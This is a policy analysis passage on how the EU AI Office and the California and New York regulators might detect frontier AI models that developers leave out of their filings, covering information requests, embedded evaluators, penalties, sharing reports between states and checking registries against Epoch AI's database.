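According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, infers that the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but 虎嗅网 notes that the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

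A request like this can reveal a second model at a company the AI Office already knows, but it can't reach a company the office has never heard of. To find such companies, the office depends more on the channels it has opened for public complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses that build products on other companies' models.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access isn't enough, because the EU AI Office still relies partly on developers' own definitions, including of "frontier". Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and the Commission has asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations. Teams inside a laboratory might come across models that do not appear in any filing. They would still need the right to look around, because otherwise the developer could choose which systems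 they saw, much as escorts lead Army auditors to the equipment.

California's law does not let the Office of Emergency Services itself inspect a developer or demand its training records, but the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a missing report or a false statement. New York's office can add to what the disclosure statement must contain without a new law, so it could ask every developer to name all its frontier models, including internal ones. New York's Attorney General announced a special AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

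New York's statute sets a small penalty for not registering, $1,000 for each day without a filing plus the company's unpaid share of the office's costs. Chip Dispatch linked the new portal to fines of $1 million, but the larger fines are for other failures, such as false statements or missing safety reports. A company with $1 billion in revenue that stayed off the list for a year would owe $365,000 in daily fines, or about 0.04% of its revenue. The same company could face a fine of up to $30 million under the EU's 3% rule.

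States could also compare the reports that a developer files with each of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If a developer described an internal model to New York but not to California, officials could ask why. This comparison would not reveal a model that the developer left out of both reports.

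Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a frontier model registry with an independent count. New York's registry doesn't take effect until 2027, and California has none. In the EU, a researcher could compare the Commission's list with the models in Epoch AI's database trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Such a comparison would need much follow-up. Suppose the database has 30 models above the threshold, the Commission's list has 24, and 22 names match. That leaves eight unmatched models in the database and two on the list. Of the eight, two might be the two on the list under other names, three might be below the threshold, one might never have been on the EU market, and the Commission might have withheld one as a trade secret. Only one would then be an unregistered model.
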